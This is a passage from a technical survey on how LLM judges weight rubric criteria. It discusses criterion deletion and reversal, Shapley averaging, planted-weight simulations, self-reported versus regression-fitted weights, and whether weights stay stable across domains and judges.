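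With 62 test cases, that is a difference of one correct verdict, which a rewording could easily produce. Accuracy is also a poor measure of a criterion's influence. If a deletion corrected three verdicts and made three others wrong, accuracy would stay the same even though six verdicts had changed.

### When criteria cover for each other

Deleting one criterion at a time gives misleading results when two criteria overlap. Suppose a rubric asks for answers to be "accurate" and "free of unsupported claims". With both criteria, the judge scores answers that contain invented facts 1 point lower than it would with neither. With either criterion alone, it scores them 0.9 points lower. Deleting either one from the full rubric therefore changes the score by only 0.1 points, and an author who tested them separately might conclude that neither matters and delete both.

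Asgari and colleagues describe the same problem in a checklist where a response has to pass every check. In their example, one flawed output fails checks B, C and D. Deleting B or C alone changes no verdict. Deleting both leaves D as the only check that catches the flaw. D also wrongly fails a correct output, but the checklist's author can no longer remove it without letting the flawed output pass.

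The solution is to add each criterion to many different subsets of the rubric and average the resulting changes in score, as Shapley values do. In the example of the invented facts, each criterion takes off 0.9 points when it is added first and 0.1 when it is added second, so its average effect is 0.5, and the two effects add up to the full point.

Deleting criteria takes little compute when a checklist judge gives a separate verdict on each check. Asgari and colleagues keep those verdicts fixed and work out what any smaller checklist would have decided, without calling the judge again. If an output fails three checks, each check gets a third of the credit for catching it. A holistic judge returns only one score, so the researcher has to have it score the responses again under every subset of the criteria.

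Ten criteria give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and scoring 200 responses under each would take 204,800 calls. One way to reduce this by sampling is to delete the criteria one at a time in a random order until none are left, then repeat with other orders. Twenty orders require at most 182 different rubrics, and each order gives one estimate for every criterion.

A method that needs fewer calls is to give each call a new random subset of the criteria, with each criterion having a 50% chance of inclusion. The effect of naming clarity is then the score gap between clear and unclear responses when the rubric includes clarity, minus the same gap when it doesn't. Suppose half the responses are clear, and scores for the same response vary between calls with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 20 calls for each of 200 responses, the standard error is about 4/√4,000, or 0.06. Using the same 20 subsets for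 all the responses would be less reliable, because any odd effect of one rubric would then affect 200 scores.

Averages over subsets include many rubrics that nobody would use, such as very short ones. They suit an author who wants to know how much each criterion contributes in general. Deleting a single criterion is the right test for an author who only wants to know whether it can be safely removed from an existing rubric, as long as the author repeats the test after every change to the rubric.

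Deleting a criterion may also change how the judge assesses the remaining ones, which *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference. The effect seems to vary between judges and tasks. In Asgari and colleagues' study, lengthening or shortening a checklist changed 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers to the same checks, little more than the 0% to 3.2% changed by rerunning an identical checklist. The effect was larger for some judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Switching between judging the criteria jointly and in separate calls changed their verdicts much more than repeating the same call did.

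### Turning a criterion into its opposite

Reversing a criterion, so that the judge should reward what it previously penalised, is a stronger test than deleting it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, which also reversed responses, tried this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Mistral-7B rewrote one criterion per conversation to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. Qwen2.5-7B then judged the same response against both versions, one criterion at a time. The responses came from two older models, Gemma and LLaMA.

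| Verdicts on the two versions | Gemma's responses | LLaMA's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Not met" for both | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Met" for both | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The paper concludes that the judge is insensitive to changes in the criterion, because it assumes that every reversal should change the verdict. But nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "not met", and many of these could be correct. If a criterion requires the response to recommend emergency care, its opposite might require the response to advise against it. A response that does neither fails both versions. Only a strict negation, such as "does not recommend emergency care", guarantees that a response meets exactly one of the two versions.

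The last row of the table is harder to excuse, because no response can meet both a criterion and its opposite. The judge found that 133 of Gemma's responses met one version and 51 met the other. If the two verdicts were unrelated, the judge would have marked about 7 responses as meeting both by chance, and it marked 8. For LLaMA, the number expected by chance was about 29, and the actual number was 31. The judge's verdict on a criterion was therefore almost unrelated to its verdict on the supposed opposite.

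Either the judge often failed to follow the wording, or some of the reversals were faulty. If a rewrite kept the original meaning, for example, a careful judge would give the same verdict both times. The judge was certainly unreliable, since 17.8% of its verdicts in the earlier test with reversed responses changed in the wrong direction, compared with 37.7% in the right one.

This is weak evidence about current judges, which are far more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, and Asgari and colleagues found that newer judges' verdicts depend heavily on the rubric's content. When they replaced their six hand-written checks with 12 written by a language model, again as a single paragraph, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.9% to 4.2%. Most of the failures came from checks for extras that the task had never required, such as advice on fixing the problem. Changing the judge model had a much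 smaller effect.

The HealthBench test concerns verdicts on single criteria, but a researcher could apply the same idea to a holistic judge by reversing one criterion in the full rubric. In the earlier example, the coefficient for clarity was 1 with the criterion and 0.6 without it, so including the criterion added 0.4. If asking for unclear answers subtracts the same amount from 0.6, the coefficient should fall to 0.2. The judge would still slightly prefer clear answers, because its preference without the criterion (0.6) is larger than the effect of the instruction (0.4). A coefficient far from 0.2 would suggest that the judge treats an unusual instruction differently from an ordinary one.

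### Removing all the criteria

Removing the whole rubric shows how much it contributes. Lin (2026) tested this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using 12 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six judges (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort) graded the same answers under three conditions. Lin measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges.

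| What the judges received | ICC | Change in average score, as a share of full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference as long as the judges had the official answer. Removing the official answer as well made them more generous, less consistent and less able to tell good answers from bad. On the five questions where scores had differed substantially, the typical spread between answers shrank to 68% of its original size. The spread held up on a mathematics question and a civics question whose answers the judges could work out for themselves. It fell to between 30% and 36% of its original size on questions where they could check answers only against the official one.

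Lin concludes that nearly all of the effect comes from the official answer. This is less certain because Lin removed the criteria first, while the official answer was still in place. The two contain much of the same information, so either may compensate for the loss of the other, as in the example of the invented facts. A fourth condition, with the criteria but no official answer, would show whether the criteria can compensate for the loss of the official answer.

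*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing the official grading rules and the official answer separately. Three LLM judges graded 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Agreement between the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77 with all the materials, 0.57 without the grading rules and 0.47 without the official answer.

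These rules include information that no model answer could supply. For example, a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning gets at most 1 point out of 10, while a wrong conclusion with good reasoning gets 2 to 4. Fifteen answers are too few for precise figures, but it makes sense that criteria matter more when a judge couldn't guess them.

Detailed criteria may also matter more for essays, which usually have no official answer. When *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) replaced a detailed essay rubric with a generic one, agreement with human graders on one task fell from 0.638 to 0.561. In Lin's study, however, the judges gave the six AI-written answers to each essay question nearly identical scores under every condition, so those questions provide little evidence about the rubric.

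Agreement between judges does not show how they weight the criteria. If removing the criteria led all six of Lin's judges to give less weight to terminology and more to reasoning, they could still agree with each other as much as before. Detecting such a shift would require a regression on item verdicts under each condition.

### Writing the weights into the rubric

If a judge's fitted weights are not the ones its developer wants, the developer can try stating the desired weights in the prompt. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested a similar approach on court decisions rather than text grading. They took 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, described each case by 45 yes/no features, and fitted a regression to the court's decisions. They then had ten language models decide the same cases and fitted a regression to each model's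 decisions.

To compare two sets of weights, they used cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₖ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₖ²))

Here the a's are the court's weights and the b's are the model's. The result is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Two sets of weights can differ in important ways and still have a fairly high similarity. The weights 4, 2 and 1 have a similarity of 0.88 with three equal weights, and of 0.57 with the reversed weights 1, 2 and 4.

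Next, Weller and Barkett put the court's weights into the prompt, describing each feature as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. Similarity rose for eight of the ten models, and the increase was statistically significant for three:

| Model | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 | 0.695 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 | 0.625 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.592 | 0.768 |

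GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini already had similarities above 0.8, so they had little room to improve. The court's weights were only a rough target because the regression predicted the court's decisions only moderately well.

The same method had little effect on a German dataset of consumer credit decisions. All five models that Weller and Barkett tested moved towards the bank's weights, but similarity rose by at most 0.24 and ended no higher than 0.21 for any model. Regressions on the case details predicted each model's decisions well, so the low similarity came from consistent weights that differed from the bank's rather than from random decisions.

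Part of the explanation may be that the models adopted some of the bank's weights but not others. The share of their weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the share on loan duration rose from 0.06 to 0.18. But the share on being a foreign worker fell for four of the five models and rose for none, although the bank had relied on it. The models may have learned in training that such attributes should not affect credit decisions. This can't explain the whole result, because foreign-worker status and the combined attribute of sex and marital status had shares of only 0.13 and 0.16 in the bank's weights. The models were also only 44% to 54% accurate, when guessing would give 50%, so they may have been unable to apply the bank's policy.

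Telling a model how its weights differed from the target was riskier. On the court cases, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's similarity by 0.755 but lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's by 0.346. On the credit cases, telling Grok that it approved too few applicants raised its approval rate from 37.5% to 99.5%.

These results suggest that stated weights can influence a judge without controlling it. Weller and Barkett used words rather than numbers, so their results don't show whether "correctness: 50%" would work better than "correctness is a strong indicator". The judge would still have to interpret a percentage, which could refer to points of the score or to a share of the variance. Importance labels also didn't help in training when Gunjal and colleagues tested them, as their model did slightly better on HealthBench when the rubric left them out.

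A developer can test whether a judge follows numerical weights by changing them. If raising the stated weight of clarity from 10% to 40% increases its share of the fitted coefficients only from 14% to 18%, the judge has responded in the right direction, but by 4 percentage points instead of 30. The test should use the same responses for each version of the rubric and include a few rewordings of the rubric, since those can also change the fitted weights. It should cover every criterion the developer cares about, because the credit results show that a judge can follow some stated weights but not others.

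If the exact weights matter, collecting a verdict on each item and combining the verdicts with a formula is safer than relying on a rubric prompt. Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches on three models and found that fitting weights to six attributes predicted the reference labels 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points better than putting the same six in a rubric prompt. However, a plain weighted sum ignores interactions between criteria.

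## Checking recovered weights against known weights, stated weights and each other

A holistic judge's true weights are unknown, so researchers can only check estimates of them indirectly. They can test the recovery method on scores made from known weights, compare the weights estimated for the judge with those it reports, or see whether different methods agree.

### Planting weights in simulated scores

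The cheapest test needs no new calls to the judge:

1. Choose a set of weights, such as 4, 2 and 1.
2. Apply them to the real item verdicts, giving each response an artificial overall score.
3. Add random noise and round the result to the judge's scale.
4. Fit the usual regression to the artificial scores.
5. Repeat a few hundred times with fresh noise, and compare the recovered weights with the planted ones.

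Real verdicts are better than invented ones because they have the correlations and uneven pass rates that make weights hard to recover. In the earlier example, where two criteria are correlated at 0.9 and have weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the regression would put the weights in the wrong order in about 2% of simulations with 200 responses and about 16% with 50.

The added noise should match all the variance the regression leaves unexplained, not just the variance between repeated runs. In the noise-ceiling example, single scores had a variance of 3.2, and the variance between repeated runs was 0.8. If the regression explains 60% of the variance in single scores, it leaves 1.28 unexplained. Adding noise with a variance of only 0.8 would make the weights look about a fifth more precise than they are.

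*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) runs a similar test on a different kind of model. It estimates how able LLM graders are and how difficult each response is to grade, simulates new data from those estimates, and fits the model again. Before comparing the two sets of estimates, it rescales the new ones to match the mean and spread of the originals. Rescaling makes sense for ability, which has no natural unit, but it would hide errors in weights. If a ridge penalty shrank weights of 4, 2 and 1 to 2, 1 and 0.5, rescaling would make the recovery look perfect.

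The basic simulation also assumes perfect verdicts, because the same verdicts generate the scores and go into the regression. To include random errors, the researcher can generate the scores from one run of item verdicts and fit the regression on the verdicts from another. This would expose the reversal described earlier, in which noisy correctness verdicts made reasoning appear to have the larger weight. It would still miss mistakes that the judge makes on every run.

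The simulation also does not test whether the judge adds up criteria. A useful further check is to simulate a judge whose criteria interact, or whose weights differ between coding and writing tasks, and see whether the analysis detects this.

### Recovering the points behind real marks

*Autorubric*'s reanalysis of chemistry exams comes close to a planted-weight test with real graders. The data contained 1,240 student answers to four questions, with a total mark for each answer and yes/no verdicts on 27 criteria across the four questions, but not the points each criterion was worth. *Autorubric* subtracted any manual adjustments from the marks and estimated the points by least squares.

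On the three questions where the regression fitted almost perfectly, all 20 weights were within 0.07 of 1 or 2. So many near-whole numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence, which is good evidence that the regression found the real points. One of the weights was 1.01, for a criterion that 93% of students met. The weight of a criterion that varies so little is usually hard to estimate, but these marks contained almost no noise.

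On the fourth question, R² was only 0.542, yet all seven weights came out as 1.00 or 2.00. The paper attributes the poor fit to the 13 holistically graded answers mentioned earlier, which got the full 9 points with every criterion unmet, and to manual adjustments of 1 or 2 points to 51 of the 298 answers.

The 13 answers that met no criteria worsened the fit without affecting the weights, which is how the weights could be so exact when the fit was so poor. The regression had no intercept, so it predicted zero for these answers whatever the weights were, and each prediction was 9 points off. Judging from the mean and spread of the scores, these errors alone would lower R² to roughly 0.5, so the adjustments probably mattered little. With an intercept, these answers would have raised the predicted score for meeting no criteria and shrunk the weights.

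A low R² is therefore a reason to look at the largest errors before rejecting the weights. The success on the other three questions is less informative about holistic judges, because those graders were adding up points.

### Planting weights in a language model

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned language models (trained finished models further on new examples) to make decisions using preset attribute weights. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one per attribute, and always chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

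The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, using data that never mentioned the planted weights. They then had both models make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights behind those choices by logistic regression. The recovered weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

These correlations may be below 1 because the models learned the known weights imperfectly, because the regression estimated the learned weights imperfectly, or both. If the two kinds of error are independent, 0.84 is the product of the correlation between known and learned weights and the correlation between learned and estimated weights, so neither can be lower than 0.84. Running the regression on 50 choices made by the exact formula would show how much of the shortfall came from the regression.

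The result is encouraging, but grading text is harder to analyse. Plunkett and colleagues knew the exact value of every attribute, so errors in item verdicts could not affect their estimates. A test closer to text grading would be to fine-tune a judge on overall scores calculated from the verdicts on real responses, then estimate its weights from new verdicts and scores. Writing the weights into the prompt would be easier, but a judge may not follow them, as the credit decisions in Weller and Barkett's study showed.

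### How well models report their weights

Plunkett and colleagues also prompted the fine-tuned models to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, and averaged ten reports for each character. They collected these reports in separate calls, without having the models make the choice first, so the models couldn't infer the weights from their own decisions.

| Reported weights compared with recovered weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
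|---|---|---|
| Original models, asked about the same characters | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the planted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't be the explanation, because the original models could also guess what people usually want in a condo, and their correlations were near zero. The researchers trained the models on reports using the planted weights of some characters as correct answers, then tested them on other characters. This training also improved reports about new characters, for whom the models had learned no planted weights.

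Errors in the recovered weights can't explain most of the gap before that training. If the regression's estimates correlated at 0.84 or higher with the weights GPT-4o was using, correcting for their errors would raise the correlation of 0.54 to 0.64 at most. GPT-4o's reports were therefore informative but far from exact. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected to produce their reports, because learning to make the choices might also have taught the models to give matching descriptions. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better or worse.

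### The attribute a model names and the one that drove its choice

A judge's explanation usually gives reasons for one decision rather than a full set of weights. Freedman and Toni (2026) tested such reasons in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. Models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each described by four attributes at a low, medium or high level. In every problem, each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. After choosing, the models named the attribute that had mattered most.

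The researchers tested four model families, with and without reasoning. For each model setting and topic, they fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. They defined an attribute's contribution to a choice as

contribution = coefficient × difference in level between the two options

The "driver" is the attribute that contributes most to the choice the regression predicts, which may not be the attribute with the largest weight. Suppose efficacy has a coefficient of 2 and safety has 1.5. If one drug is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, the contributions are 2 and 3, so safety is the driver. A judge that names safety here is right, even though it generally gives efficacy more weight.

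The regressions predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. The match rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano on software without reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini on policy with reasoning. It was almost the same overall, 61.3%, when the researchers asked the same model in a fresh call to rate how decisive each attribute was. When they replaced one of the drug attributes with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random.

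### A false report or a wrong model of the judge

Many of the mismatches are little evidence of whether the reports were accurate. When the regression predicts the wrong choice, its driver favours the option the model rejected, so a model that names a reason for its actual choice will fail to match, however accurate the reason is. If models always name an attribute favouring their choice, the match rate can be at most about 80% overall, and it is 61.0/80.4, or 76%, when the regression predicts correctly.

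Some of the other mismatches are close calls, where two attributes matter almost equally and naming the second is only slightly inaccurate. When Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the model's actual choice, the named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of the cases where the top two contributions were closest, and in 11.0% of the cases where they were furthest apart.

To test the remaining disagreements, the researchers took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the driver identified by the regression. They removed information about one of these attributes from both options and asked again. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. When they instead set the attribute to "medium" for both options, the choice changed in 59.6% of cases for the driver and 30.6% for the named attribute. The regression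 therefore identified the more influential attribute more often than the model did.

Some of these choices would have changed anyway. Across the main experiment, two versions of the same problem led to different choices about 27% of the time. That figure includes the effect of reordering the options and attributes, which the removal test held fixed, so the baseline for the removal test is probably lower. Without that baseline, the 30.6% is only weak evidence that the named attributes had any influence.

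The same approach works for a holistic judge. Suppose the judge reports that clarity counts for 30% of the score, but a regression gives it 5%. The judge should first report its weights several times in separate calls, because an unstable report can't match anything closely. The largest correlation that can be expected between two sets of weights is

√(reliability of the stated weights × reliability of the recovered weights)

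If stated and recovered weights have reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, their correlation would be only 0.72 even if the judge reported its weights perfectly. If the correlation is much lower, the researcher can test a criterion on which the two disagree. Suppose the judge states a weight of 30% for clarity, but the regression recovers 5%. The researcher can edit the clarity of responses and compare the effect on scores with the effects of similar edits for the other criteria. An effect close to 5% of the total would suggest that the judge's report is wrong, and one close to 30% would suggest that the regression is. The researcher also has to check that both figures measure the same thing, since a criterion worth 30% of the points can account for a much smaller share of the variance in scores.

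### Good reconstruction without sensitivity

Human judges often state weights that differ from those fitted to their decisions, so the same mismatch in an LLM judge would not be surprising. A disagreement between two behavioural methods is more serious, because both depend on the judge's actual scores.

Bhat and Varma (2026), in *What makes the whole?*, found such a disagreement. They tested four models with three prompts on four datasets, covering summaries, dialogue and essays. The judges gave an overall score and a score on each attribute, and the researchers tested whether

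- a combination of the attribute scores could reproduce the overall score
- the inferred weights were stable and similar to those of human raters
- the attribute scores were useful for diagnosis
- damaging one trait had the expected effect.

The attribute scores reproduced the overall scores well, with R² between 0.755 and 0.934, but the order of importance they implied was almost unrelated to the human order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was between −0.07 and 0.20. A tau of 0.20 means 60% of attribute pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Targeted damage to the texts then showed that reproducing the overall scores well did not imply sensitivity to the damaged attribute.

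Only the abstract of this study appears to be public. It omits the models' names, how much the scores changed after the damage, and whether the attribute scores came from the same call as the overall score.

A halo effect could produce this combination. Suppose a judge forms a general impression with a variance of 1. It gives five attribute scores, each equal to the impression plus noise with a variance of 0.25, and an overall score equal to the impression plus noise with a variance of 0.10. A regression of the overall score on the attribute scores then explains 87% of the variance and gives every attribute a weight of 0.19. But the attribute scores don't affect the overall score. All six scores depend on the same impression, so an edit that damages correctness but leaves the impression intact changes none of them.

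The judges may disagree with human raters because their priorities differ, but highly correlated traits also make the order of fitted weights unstable, for people as well as for models. A tau near zero is stronger evidence of different priorities if each order is reproducible. Cao and colleagues checked this for their judges by fitting weights to separate halves of the data. After the usual correction for the smaller samples, reliability was between 0.911 and 0.986, so noise can't explain most of the differences they found between judges. A stable weight can still be wrong, since the same halo effect would be present in both halves.

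Bhat and Varma found that the structure of the rubric affected how the scores combined far more than the choice of model did, explaining 38.4% of the variance compared with 2.2%. This suggests that a judge's apparent weights may depend more on the required answer format than on which model is judging.

### Comparing a regression with edits

A researcher can compare the two methods by using the regression to predict the effect of each edit:

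predicted change = w₁Δc₁ + w₂Δc₂ + … + wₖΔcₖ

Each Δc is the change in an item verdict after the edit. The prediction includes every verdict because an edit can change more than its target. For example, if an inserted error lowers the correctness verdict by 2 points and the clarity verdict by 0.5, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.2, the predicted fall in the overall score is 1.3 points. If the actual fall averages 0.4, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 0.6, the correctness weight probably includes the effect of something else.

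If the verdicts don't change, the predicted fall is zero, and a match proves very little. The judge in the halo example would pass this test whenever it missed the damage, which is another reason to have a different model or a person check the edits.

Changing the rubric can also make a regression on old verdicts less accurate. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a rubric with six attributes and predicted their new choices from attribute verdicts collected earlier. The predictions were 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those for the judges' original choices. An ablation study should therefore collect fresh item verdicts on at least some responses, in case the new rubric has changed how the judge evaluates them.

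### Why consistent weights are not a mechanism

The judge might not be calculating a weighted sum even if every method gave the same weights. Hoffman pointed out that different procedures can produce the same scores, and Cao and colleagues say that their fitted weights describe a judge's behaviour, "not its internal computation".

Researchers can study the computation directly in models whose internals are open. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) examined Themis and Prometheus, two small models trained to grade text. Each has 32 layers that process the text one after another. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each word.

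The researchers put one error into a news summary, such as a wrong name or verb tense. While the judge read the damaged version, they replaced the judge's internal activity at one place with its activity from the clean version. If this moved the rating back towards its original value, that place was involved in processing the error. Below layer 15, attention compared the relevant words and passed the result to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in later layers then turned that result into a rating, which became readable at around layer 26 in Themis and 25 in Prometheus.

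The effect of a wrong preposition on attention spread to neighbouring words, while the effect of a wrong name or number stayed on the altered word. Themis's rating settled at 2 for wrong names and reversed meanings, 3 for most other errors and 4 for wrong tenses. These ratings resemble a set of weights, but the experiments traced errors rather than rubric criteria. They don't show whether the judge scores each criterion separately before combining the scores. The researchers also kept only the summaries whose rating changed, so the results leave out errors that the judge missed or ignored.

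Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied five open models on tasks such as judging grammar, sentence similarity and the better of two responses. They found a group of components that the models used both for ratings from 1 to 5 and for yes/no or other labels. Separate components then converted the internal judgment into the requested format, which could produce inconsistent answers. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences as 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

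Weights fitted to ratings might therefore differ from weights fitted to yes/no answers even if the underlying evaluation is the same. None of these models is among the strongest current judges, and the tasks didn't involve weighing a long rubric, so it is unclear how far the finding extends.

### Interpreting disagreements

Most disagreements between methods have several possible causes. In the 2024 study by Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, for example, conciseness had a small statistical weight, barely correlating with the score, but editing responses to compress them greatly lowered the score.

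| Disagreement | Likely causes | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The regression weight is large, but edits barely change the score | Halo, a correlated quality that has the real effect, or edits that the judge misses | Have another model or a person confirm that the edits worked |
| The regression weight is small, but edits change the score a lot | Little natural variation, extreme edits, unintended changes, or a preference for a middle level | Make milder edits in both directions |
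| Edits change the score, but deleting the criterion doesn't | The judge rewards the quality by default, or another criterion covers it | Refit the regression under the shorter rubric, and delete overlapping criteria together |
| Deleting the criterion changes the score, but edits don't | The deletion acted as a rewording or changed how the judge read other criteria, or the edits failed | Compare with several harmless rewordings, and collect new verdicts |
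| Stated and recovered weights differ | An inaccurate or unstable report, a faulty regression, or different definitions of weight | Repeat the reports, then edit the criteria that differ most |
| Ratings and pairwise choices give different weights | Conversion to the output format, a coarse scale, or position bias | Use the same responses in both formats, and swap the order of each pair |
| Simulations recover the planted weights, but edits contradict the real regression | Verdict errors that recur on every run, an omitted influence such as length, or a rule that isn't additive | Use another source of verdicts, and add length and plausible interactions |
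| Two halves of the data give different weights | Too few responses, or highly correlated criteria | Collect mixed cases, or report one weight for the group |

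## Whether the weights hold across prompts, domains and judges

A regression describes one judge, with one prompt, on one set of responses. The weights can shift when any of these changes, and the effect of using different responses is the easiest to mistake for a change in the judge.

The judge in the eight-score example adds 1 point for completeness if the answer is wrong and 3 if it is correct. If the criteria are independent, an additive regression therefore finds

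weight of completeness = 1 + 2 × (share of answers that are correct)

Suppose this judge scores answers to school questions, 90% of which are correct, and answers to research questions, 10% of which are correct. Completeness gets a weight of 2.8 on the school questions and 1.2 on the research questions. If half the answers in each domain are complete, correctness and clarity keep their weights of 4 and 1. The judge uses the same eight scores in both domains, though a researcher comparing the two regressions might conclude that it applies a different standard to each.

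Unequal noise in the item verdicts can also make a stable judge look unstable. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, for example, found that coherence ratings were unreliable on HelpSteer-2 but had a reliability of at least 0.70 on TopicalChat, a set of conversations. If a criterion has a true weight of 1 in two domains and is uncorrelated with the other criteria, verdicts with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 would shrink its estimated weight to 0.8 in one domain and 0.5 in the other.

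### Telling a changed judge from changed material

When only the prompt changes, the researcher can score the same responses with both prompts. Domains are harder to compare because their responses have to differ. One solution is to add the interaction between correctness and completeness to the regression. If the judge is the same in both domains, all the coefficients should then match.

Another solution is to reweight the responses so that both domains have the same mix. To make correct answers count for half of the school sample, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each wrong one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. After the same correction to the research sample, completeness has a weight of 2 in both domains. Reweighting makes the estimates less precise, because 1,000 answers weighted this way carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. It corrects only for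 differences the researcher has recorded.

A bootstrap can then check whether the remaining difference could be due to chance. It draws a new sample from the existing data, with replacement, and refits both regressions. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. If several responses share a question, the bootstrap should draw whole questions rather than individual responses. To compare two prompts, it should use the same draw for both, because much of the error is then shared and cancels out. For example, if each weight has a standard error of 0.10, the difference between two separate domains has a standard error of 0.14, while the difference between two prompts whose errors correlate at 0.8 has a standard error of 0.06.

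A single regression on both domains can also test the difference:

score = b + aD + w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ + v₁(D × c₁) + … + vₖ(D × cₖ) + error

Here D is 0 for the first domain and 1 for the second, and each v is the change in a criterion's weight. With five criteria and four domains, there are 15 changes relative to the first domain. If the tests were independent, at least one change would look significant at the 5% level about 54% of the time, even for a perfectly stable judge. A joint test of whether all 15 are zero avoids this problem.

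With many small domains, a multilevel model is more useful. It treats each domain's weight as an overall average plus a deviation, and estimates how much the deviations typically vary. It also pulls imprecise estimates toward the average. Suppose clarity has an average weight of 1.0, the true weights vary between domains with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one domain gives an estimate of 1.6 with a standard error of 0.3. The model keeps 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.3²), or 31%, of the difference from the average, which gives an estimate of about 1.18 for that domain. Three or four domains are too few for this method, because the variation between domains can't be estimated well from so few.

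Researchers often summarise stability by correlating two lists of weights. A correlation ignores overall scale, which suits logistic regression, where a noisier judge gets smaller weights on every criterion. But the correlation is meaningful only with dozens of criteria, since across five weights it could take almost any value by chance. Noise in each list also limits how high the correlation can be.

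To find the ceiling, the researcher fits the weights on two random halves of the data and correlates the results. This understates the reliability of the full fit, because each half has only half the data. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between the halves. If r is 0.837, the reliability is 1.674/1.837, or 0.911. As with stated and recovered weights, the highest correlation we can expect between two lists is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two lists with reliabilities of 0.911 and 0.986 should correlate at about 0.95 if the true weights are the same.

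### How much judges differ

These figures come from JudgeProfile (September 2026), in which 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes. Cao and colleagues took the pairs from 17 public sources, including chatbot comparisons, summaries and tests of instruction-following. The judges compared each pair on one attribute per call, once with the responses in each order, which took 182.7 million calls.

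The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to each judge's overall choices, with a mild penalty on large weights. They compared the weights of 19 judges, leaving out two small Qwen models that chose the second response about 80% of the time. Weights from two halves of the same judge's data had correlations of 0.837 to 0.973, which correspond to reliabilities of 0.911 to 0.986, while the average correlation between different judges was only 0.609.

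To check how much of that gap was noise, Cao and colleagues simulated 19 judges with identical weights, keeping each real judge's attribute verdicts. The weights recovered from the simulated choices correlated at 0.944 on average, so noise explains little of the difference. Dividing by 0.944 to correct for noise raises the correlation from 0.609 to 0.645. For 85 of the 87 attributes (all but depth and friendliness), the real judges' weights also varied more than the simulated judges' weights did in at least 95% of the simulations.

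Two judges could still get different weights because their attribute verdicts differ in quality. The researchers therefore refitted every judge's choices using the 19 judges' majority verdict on each attribute. The average correlation between judges' weights was 0.575, slightly lower than before, and the regressions predicted the choices almost as well (82.0% instead of 82.2%). However, when a judge sees an attribute differently from the majority, this method may treat the disagreement as a difference in weight. Since both methods found large differences between judges' weights, neither problem is likely to explain all of the variation.

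The weights changed more than those correlations suggest. The average weight of harmfulness was 5.7 times the size of a typical attribute's with the judges' own verdicts, but 2.5 times with shared verdicts. Correctness of the final answer outweighed the quality of the response's strategy by 4.3 to 3.2 with the judges' own verdicts, while strategy led by 3.9 to 3.3 with shared ones. The overall choices were the same in both analyses, so a report of a judge's weights is incomplete without the source of the item verdicts.

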